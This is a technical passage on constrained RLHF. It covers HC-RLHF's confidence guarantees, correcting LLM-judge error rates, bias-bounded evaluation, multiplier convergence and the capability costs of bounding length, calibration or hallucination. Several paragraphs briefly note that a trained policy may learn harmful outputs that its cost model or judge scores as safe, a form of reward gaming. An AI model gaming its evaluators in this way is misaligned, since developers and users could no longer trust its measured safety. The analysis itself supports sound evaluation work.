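The guarantee holds because HC-RLHF can return a model that breaks the limit only if the upper limit from step 3 falls below the model's true average cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This requires the test prompts to be new. If a developer gets "no solution found", changes a setting and tests again on the same prompts, the guarantee no longer holds at the stated level. "No solution found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee.

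### What HC-RLHF's experiments and guarantee cover

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, all with $\delta=0.1$, which permits a 10% failure rate. They ran 30 trials on the smallest model, each with 1,000 resampled training examples and a limit of 0. None returned a model that broke the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. But they resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Every candidate also passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches a bad model.

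HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were each tested on Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. Each setting was run only once, so the results show that the pessimistic constraint can help but not how reliably it does.

They also had a GPT-4 model compare responses to 100 new prompts:

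| Model | HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF | Less helpful | More harmless | Less harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 55% | 30% | 46% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 29% | 49% | 33% |

The lead in helpfulness is clear on both models. With only 100 prompts, the lead in harmlessness is at the edge of statistical significance.

The guarantee covers only the learned cost model's average score, not actual harm, and it applies only to prompts from the same distribution and responses sampled in the same way. The cost model also scored the responses during training, so if the policy has learned to write harmful text that the cost model scores as safe, the final test will miss it, even on new prompts. Because the bound is on an average, some individual responses may also be harmful.

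The zero point of the cost scale is another weakness, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the training term that sets it in Safe RLHF. An average cost below 0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that typical responses are safe.

A developer can use the same steps for hallucinations, replacing the cost model with a count of false answers. Zero has a clear meaning on this measure (no false answers), but the count's accuracy still depends on whoever checks the answers.

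### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers usually have a language model judge them. Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $s$ the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

$$m=s\,h+f\,(1-h)\quad\text{so that}\quad h=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge catches half of all fabrications and raises no false alarms, a measured 8% means a true rate of 16%. To enforce a 10% bound with this judge, the developer would have to require a measured rate of at most 5%. False alarms have the opposite effect:

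| Fabrications caught | False alarms | True rate if the judge flags 8% | Flagged share at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 16% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 5% | 3.5% | 13.5% |

A larger test set can't correct these errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that published evaluations typically give the raw figure without a confidence interval.

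People have to label some answers to estimate $s$ and $f$, and those estimates are uncertain too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in the test. With a bias bound $b$, $n_J$ answers that only the judge has labelled, and $n_1$ hallucinated and $n_0$ sound answers that people have labelled, the model passes at 95% confidence if the judge flags less than

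$$b'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{b'(1-b')}{n_J}+b^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}+(1-b)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}}\qquad\text{where}\quad b'=f+(s-f)\,b$$

Suppose people label 500 answers and find 50 hallucinations. The judge flags 45 of these and 9 of the 450 sound answers, so $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 2%. If the judge alone then labels 10,000 more answers, the threshold is 9.5%, and a model needs a true rate below roughly 8.5% to pass. If the developer knew $s$ and $f$ exactly, the threshold would be 10.3%. Most of the margin therefore comes from uncertainty about the judge, and adding human labels would reduce it far more than adding judged answers.

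Using a poor judge can be worse than using human labels alone. For a model with a true rate of 8%, Feng and colleagues' formulas imply that adding the judge that catches only half of all fabrications makes the test less likely to pass the model. In their tests of toxicity classifiers and the chat model Alpaca-7B, the method kept the rate of wrong passes near the intended 5%. This control is approximate because it relies on normal approximations, which become less accurate when there are few human labels or failures are rare.

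*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of labels to estimate the failure rate itself. Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labelled answers and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's flag rates on those answers and on the larger set. Suppose people find hallucinations in 9% of their sample, and the judge flags 10% of that sample but 9.5% of the larger set. With a weight of 0.8 on the difference, the estimate is $9-0.8\times0.5=8.6\%$. The weight is smaller when the judge is worse, which keeps the estimate closer to the rate from the human labels.

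The human-labelled answers should come from the finished model, because a judge's error rates can depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He measured a judge's quality as $s-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's.

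Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, where the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the models, the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two almost equally accurate models.

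This matters when a developer measures the judge's errors on the reference model and reuses those measurements after training. Training changes the answers, and if the same judge supplied the training signal, the policy may have learned to make the kinds of errors the judge misses.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

A judge's score may also change when someone reformats an answer without changing its content. In March 2026, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, proposed a way to limit the effect of such changes on a judge's scores:

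1. Score a fixed batch of answers.
2. Make an irrelevant change to one answer, such as new formatting or a paraphrase, and score the batch again. Repeat this many times and calculate the root-mean-square change in the scores, $\Delta$.
3. Shrink all the scores towards a central value by a factor $\alpha$.
4. Add random Gaussian noise, up to a maximum that depends on $\Delta$.

If $M(D)$ is the list of final scores for batch $D$, and $D'$ is the batch after a random irrelevant change, the method guarantees

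$$\Pr\big(\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big)\le\delta$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences, and $\tau$ is now the largest acceptable change. If the developer splits the risk $\delta$ evenly between the effect of the change and the noise, the method requires $\alpha\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}<\tau$. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha\Delta$ must be below 0.035. A judge with $\Delta=0.5$ would have to have its scores shrunk to less than 7% of their original spread.

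The guarantee comes mostly from shrinking the scores. Adding noise makes two sets of scores differ more, and the guarantee holds for any amount of noise below the maximum, however small. Shrinking every score to the same value would meet any limit but make the scores useless, so the guarantee has to come with evidence that the scores still distinguish good answers from bad.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult chat prompts. Correlations between the adjusted scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%, and most were above 80%. The paper gives $\tau$ as 0.5 in most places but 0.05 in its list of settings, so it is unclear how strict the tested guarantee was.

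The guarantee applies to one batch and to the kinds of change the developer measured. It extends to an unmeasured bias only if that bias affects the scores no more than the measured ones do. The sensitivity $\Delta$ is an estimate, and if it is too low, the true risk exceeds $\delta$.

The method also doesn't check whether the judge is right. A judge that misses the same half of all fabrications regardless of formatting has no sensitivity to formatting, but a measured rate of 8% would mean a true rate of 16%. Finding that error requires human labels. Measuring sensitivity is still useful for a hallucination bound because it shows whether the measured rate would change if the model only learned a different style.

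### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who has to decide whether a model meets its bound should ask for the following:

1. The exact bound, including what counts as a violation, the denominator, the confidence level and the date when the developer fixed them. This should be before the test.
2. The number of test answers and violations, and the upper limit with the method used to calculate it. A statement such as "8%, below the 10% bound" isn't enough.
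3. Where the test prompts came from, how they compare with the prompts users send, and separate results for important groups of prompts.
4. Evidence that the test prompts played no part in training or in choosing a version, and a count of all the versions and judges tested, including those that failed.
5. The settings used to generate the answers, which should match those in the released service.
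6. The judge's rates of missed violations and false alarms on human-labelled answers from the finished model, with confidence intervals. Fiedler recommends also stating whether the result is raw or corrected, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.
7. Whether the judge or cost model in the test also supplied the training signal. If it did, the reviewer should ask for a second check by people or an unrelated judge.
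8. How much the measured rate changes when someone reformats or paraphrases the answers.
9. The minimum answer rate and the results for other biases, measured on the same version of the model.
10. What the developer will do if the model fails, and which changes to the model, prompts or settings will require a new test.

If the developer can't provide items 2, 4 and 6, the reviewer should treat the bound as a training target that nobody has yet shown the model to meet.

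## Costs in training speed and capability

Bounding a bias may mean that training needs more steps before the policy and the multiplier converge, and each step may take more computation because the bias has to be measured. The finished model may also score lower on the reward or lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

### Steps until the policy settles

The policy and the multiplier can circle the solution indefinitely, which is the oscillation described earlier. Let $u$ be the amount by which the average length exceeds its bound, and $v$ the amount by which the multiplier exceeds its correct value, in units that make both step sizes equal to $\alpha$. The two updates are then:

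$$u\leftarrow u-\alpha v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\alpha u$$

The solution is the point where both variables are zero, but each step moves at right angles to the line to that point. If both updates use the old values and $\alpha=0.1$, the distance to the solution grows by 0.5% per step. After one full circle, which takes about 63 steps, the run is 37% further from the solution than when it started. If the second update uses the new $u$, the run keeps circling at about the same distance.

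The usual convergence theorems guarantee that the average position over many circles is close to the solution. Suppose a policy's average length swings between 300 and 500 tokens. A service that picked a saved version at random for each request would average about 400 tokens and meet a bound of 400. But developers normally release the last version, which could average anything from 300 to 500.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) aims to guarantee that the last version itself converges. Its *optimistic* method first makes a trial update of the policy and the multiplier. It then returns to the starting values and makes the real updates, using the trial multiplier for the policy and the trial policy's bias for the multiplier, so that each update accounts for the expected change in the other.

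If training could choose any distribution, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]+\lVert\lambda^\star-\lambda_t\rVert^2\;\le\;C\rho^{\,t-1}$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\lambda_t$ are the policy and multipliers after $t$ updates, $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is below 1. The distance to the solution therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per update. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that meets every constraint with a margin, and a reference model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

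For a real network, the theorem guarantees only that the last version comes near the solution. The remaining error can be up to $2/(1-\rho)$ times a term that reflects the inaccuracy of each policy update, or 200 times that term if $\rho=0.99$. The term also depends on the minimum probability, which is tiny because there are so many possible responses. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many steps to plan for.

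A small example in the paper has only two responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic updates converged but the standard ones never did. The order of the standard updates also matters. Near the solution, with a natural-gradient policy step, the swings grow by about 2% per update if the policy and multiplier both use old values, but shrink by about 1.5% if the multiplier is updated first and the policy uses its new value.

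Many implementations update the policy before the multiplier, which is the less stable order. *LACONIC* trains the policy on a batch with the old multiplier, then updates the multiplier from the same batch, which the policy generated before its update. Updating the multiplier first would take no extra computation, but it is unknown whether this would help much in a large, noisy run.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B to be helpful within a limit on harmfulness. They used ordinary PPO for the policy and changed only the multiplier's update, replacing the current violation $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. Adding up these terms gives the running total of violations plus the latest violation. The new update is therefore the controller by Stooke and colleagues described earlier, with $K_P=K_I$ and $K_D=0$, except that it sets the logarithm of the multiplier instead of the multiplier itself. The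 change requires storing only one extra number per constraint.

The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended up less safe. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. The experiment supports using the correction when step sizes may be too large, but it doesn't show that the correction outperforms a well-tuned multiplier or reduces the number of steps.

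Other methods avoid the circling. One trains the policy almost to its optimum for each value of the multiplier, which requires many times more policy updates. Another calculates the best multiplier from the formula for the ideal distribution, then trains the policy once with that multiplier fixed. The second method needs much less compute, but the network may not reach the ideal distribution, and then the calculated multiplier can fail to keep the bias within the bound.

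No one seems to have published how many extra training steps a bound requires. A developer can measure this by training with and without the bound and comparing how many steps the reward takes to level off. For the bounded run, the count should continue until the measured bias has also stopped swinging.

### What it costs to measure each bias

Counting tokens takes almost no time, and a length bound can speed up training because generating responses is a large part of the work. *LACONIC*'s training steps were 19% faster than those of ordinary GRPO and used 22% less GPU memory. The time per token hardly changed, so the savings came from shorter responses, and a bound that doesn't shorten responses wouldn't produce the same savings.

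A Brier term is also trivial to calculate, but it requires knowing whether each answer is correct. Training on mathematics or code already includes this check, but for open-ended questions someone has to supply reference answers or pay for a judge. The model also has to write more. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the uncertainty analysis more than doubled response length, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence from both the reasoning and the prediction. No comparison of wall-clock training time with and without a Brier term seems to be available.

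Hallucination checks are far more expensive. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three ways to check long answers, using models with 14 billion parameters. FActScore and VeriScore split an answer into separate claims and look for evidence for each. The paper's own method uses two local models. One compares the answer with a list of facts prepared before training, and the other judges from its own knowledge whether each claim is true. These are the averages per answer over 50 answers:

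| Check | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time, one at a time | Time, up to 100 in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 55,666 | 5,702 | 198 s | 10.6 s |
| VeriScore | 33 | 335,910 | 3,443 | 235 s | 10.9 s |
| Local models | 0 | 1,458 | 855 | 57 s | 2.0 s |

The training runs used 64 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. At the rate in the table, FActScore would need about 26,000 searches per training step.

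The paper also reports timings for whole training steps on 16 H100 GPUs. Generating the responses took 35 seconds, and updating the model and other work took 50. Checking with FActScore added 1,056 seconds, which made the step about 13 times as long. Checking with the local models instead added 127 seconds, which made it 2.5 times as long.

Preparing the fact lists and training the local models took about 20 hours on four GPUs. Including this setup, the total elapsed time falls below FActScore's after about 78 training steps, and the total GPU hours after about 20. But the local model used to check claims was right only 83% of the time on a balanced test set, and it may have learned the same falsehoods as the policy. A bound enforced with it would need a separate test with a more accurate checker.

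Chen and colleagues made their factuality training two to four times faster by checking whole responses instead of individual claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the resulting signal as sparser but more robust.

Training the policy requires a score for every response, but the multiplier can be updated from occasional measurements. For calibration error, the measurement takes longer than the scoring. Generating 10,000 held-out answers at the rate above (512 responses in 35 seconds) would take about 11 minutes, as long as eight training steps without a hallucination check.

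### Comparing two runs fairly

Suppose method A has no length bound and method B has one. These figures are invented:

| Method | Steps | Hours | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 4 | 60% |
| A | 200 | 10 | 10 | 64% |
| B | 100 | 2.5 | 2 | 57% |
| B | 200 | 5 | 5 | 62% |
| B | 400 | 10 | 10 | 63% |

A leads B by two points after 200 steps each, but B leads by two points after five hours each because its shorter responses let it take twice as many steps. At a KL divergence of 10, A leads by one point. The comparison at equal training time also depends on how long training runs, since A is ahead again after ten hours.

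Comparing methods at equal compute is right for a developer with a fixed training budget. The compute should include the runs spent on finding a penalty weight, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' comparison with PPO. Comparing at equal steps shows how much each method gains per update. Comparing at equal KL divergence shows how much accuracy each method gains for the same movement away from the reference model, which is useful when over-optimisation is a concern.

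The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, so a response half as long has half the divergence for the same average change per token. When methods produce responses of different lengths, reporting the divergence per token is also useful.

Test conditions also need to match. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran published reasoning models with the same decoding budgets, checkers and dataset versions. On AIME 2024, the published scores of STILL-3-1.5B and Polaris-7B were 7.9 and 6.1 points above the rerun scores. Some of the original scores averaged many samples, so the gaps partly reflect different ways of scoring. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting each model's accuracy against the number of samples. For a length bound, the horizontal axis could be total tokens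 used, since a model whose answers are half as long can try each question twice with the same number of tokens.

The choice of baseline alone can change the measured loss of accuracy. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ordinary GRPO got 60.4% of mathematics questions right when they read its confidence from token probabilities, and 57.4% when it had to state a confidence. RLCR, which adds a Brier term and requires stated confidence, got 56.5%. The Brier term seems to lower accuracy by 3.9 or 0.9 points, depending on the baseline. The smaller figure isolates the effect of the Brier term, while the larger one also includes the effect of asking for a confidence.

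Chen and colleagues' text-to-SQL results are similarly ambiguous. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, their 7-billion-parameter constrained model scored 61.9%. The method with hand-designed rewards scored 60.9% when they reran it, but its developers had reported 63.1%.

### Real losses and false progress

Researchers who study safety training call the loss of ability an *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on a general set of tests:

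$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\text{model before})-\Phi(\text{model after})$$

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same comparison for reasoning and counts a tax only if the score falls. For a bias bound, the unbounded comparison model recommended earlier is a better baseline. The choice of baseline can change the sign of the tax. For example, *LACONIC*'s main model was slightly less accurate than its starting model but more accurate than that starting model after ordinary GRPO.

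There is good evidence that safety training can reduce ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on either of two safety datasets made it less harmful but also less accurate on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But it also cites a study in which one of these datasets improved reasoning on some benchmarks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites losses from RLHF in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and notes that the known remedies still leave a small loss. None of this work tests a bias bound, but a bound could reduce the same kinds of ability.

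The tax view's reasoning holds for the training objective, because a bound rules out some policies and the best one left can't score higher than the best one overall. Whether users lose anything depends on how much of the lost reward reflected real quality. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments, quality peaked and then fell as the reward kept rising, so stopping at the peak gave up only reward that didn't reflect better quality.

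Tu and colleagues found similar false progress in factual question answering. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 17.1% for the reasoning model. A version with only supervised reasoning training left 76 unanswered, so the supervised stage probably caused most of the change. A bound on wrong answers would make such a model decline more questions again. The number of correct answers would then fall because the model made fewer lucky guesses, which would look like a loss of ability.

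But a model can also answer more questions because it has improved. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-V3 left 480. R1 also had higher accuracy on shared questions (34.6% vs. 27.5%) and lower calibration error (0.317 vs. 0.496). A limit on how often R1 answers would have hidden part of that gain.

Tests outside the training domain help to separate the two cases, because a model has less chance to exploit the training reward there. *LACONIC* trained on mathematics and tested on general knowledge and logic:

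| Training | GPQA | LSAT | MMLU | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bound | 28.9% | 24.6% | 43.3% | 32.3% | 2,125 |
| LACONIC | 27.2% | 24.5% | 43.4% | 31.7% | 1,196 |
| L1-Max (upper limit) | 28.7% | 26.6% | 38.5% | 31.3% | 1,652 |
| L1-Exact (target length) | 22.9% | 25.2% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 1,205 |

The bounded model used 44% fewer tokens and scored about half a point lower on average. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the models are small and had little ability on two of the tests to begin with. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The larger losses for L1-Exact suggest that requiring an exact length lowers scores more than setting a maximum.

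A Brier term can reduce accuracy more. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming, it solved 26.7% of LiveCodeBench v5 problems with RLCR and 32.0% with ordinary GRPO. On HumanEval+, an easier test, the scores were 93.1% and 94.4%. DCPO, their method with separate rewards, scored 31.4% on LiveCodeBench and 94.7% on HumanEval+, with even lower calibration error. Most of the loss therefore came from how RLCR combines accuracy and calibration, and a developer could avoid it without giving up calibration.

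The scoring rule also affects accuracy. Damani and colleagues tested a toy task in which the model had to predict which of several options came next. With the Brier score, the model got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of 0.02. With a logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got nothing right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the score uses natural logarithms, an attempt with honestly stated confidence has a higher expected reward than such an invalid answer only when the chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

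Another option is to change the training method. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than GRPO, even outside the training domain, but a smaller gain in accuracy. If supervised training meets the calibration bound, using it means giving up the extra accuracy GRPO would have added.

### Tracing the trade-off curve

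To find where a bound starts to reduce quality substantially, a developer can train several models with different bounds and plot each model's quality against its bias measured on test prompts. The plot should use measured bias rather than the bound because a model trained with a 1,000-token budget may average 1,600 tokens in use. The runs should share the same starting model, data and compute, and include one without a bound.

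*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* has data for a curve of this kind, although it varied reward weights instead of bounds. Qwen2.5-14B earned reward for covering known facts, for being accurate about them, and for making only claims that a checker judged true. On questions that call for long, encyclopedic answers, the results were:

| Weight on coverage | Weight on truthfulness | Claims supported by evidence | Recall |
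|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 42.4% | 0.678 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 49.0% | 0.695 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 51.2% | 0.692 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 55.2% | 0.681 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 67.9% | 0.434 |
| 0 | 1 | 72.4% | 0.369 |

Recall is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by 32, capped at 1. Through the fourth row, the share of unsupported claims fell from 58% to 45% with no loss of recall. In the fifth row it fell to 32%, but answers lost over a third of their supported claims. Part of that loss came from removing the coverage reward entirely. A developer who wants fewer than 45% unsupported claims should try more settings between the fourth and fifth rows before accepting such a loss.

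Each point on the curve needs both the training reward and a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or accuracy on free-form questions. Comparing them with the unbounded run helps to explain what the bound did:

| Training reward | Separate quality measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds or rises | The bound removed false progress |
| Falls | Falls | The bound has a real cost |
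| Holds | Falls | The bound caused damage that the reward misses |
| Holds | Holds | The bound is free, or the model would have met it anyway |

The multiplier measures how steeply the training objective falls as the bound tightens, at each setting of the bound, but it doesn't measure the loss in quality. A looser bound allows every policy that a tighter one does, so if it gives a lower training objective, the cause must be noise or unfinished training.

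Small capability losses are hard to detect. At about 50% accuracy, distinguishing a one-percentage-point drop from sampling noise takes roughly 19,000 questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same ones. Differences between training seeds add more noise. A developer who can't train with several seeds at every bound should repeat the two or three runs closest to the preferred bound with new seeds.

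The curve should also show important groups of prompts separately. When *LACONIC*'s budget fell from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens, accuracy dropped by 1.9 points on MATH and 6.7 on AIME 2024.

A bound is too tight when the next reduction in bias isn't worth what the model would lose. The developer should therefore decide how much loss to accept for a given reduction before seeing the results. For length, this could be the accuracy they would give up to save a certain amount per query. For hallucinations, it could be the number of correct answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer. In Wei and colleagues' experiment on CRAG, raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 removed 1.7 correct answers for every wrong one it removed. A medical service might accept that loss, but a trivia app probably wouldn't.
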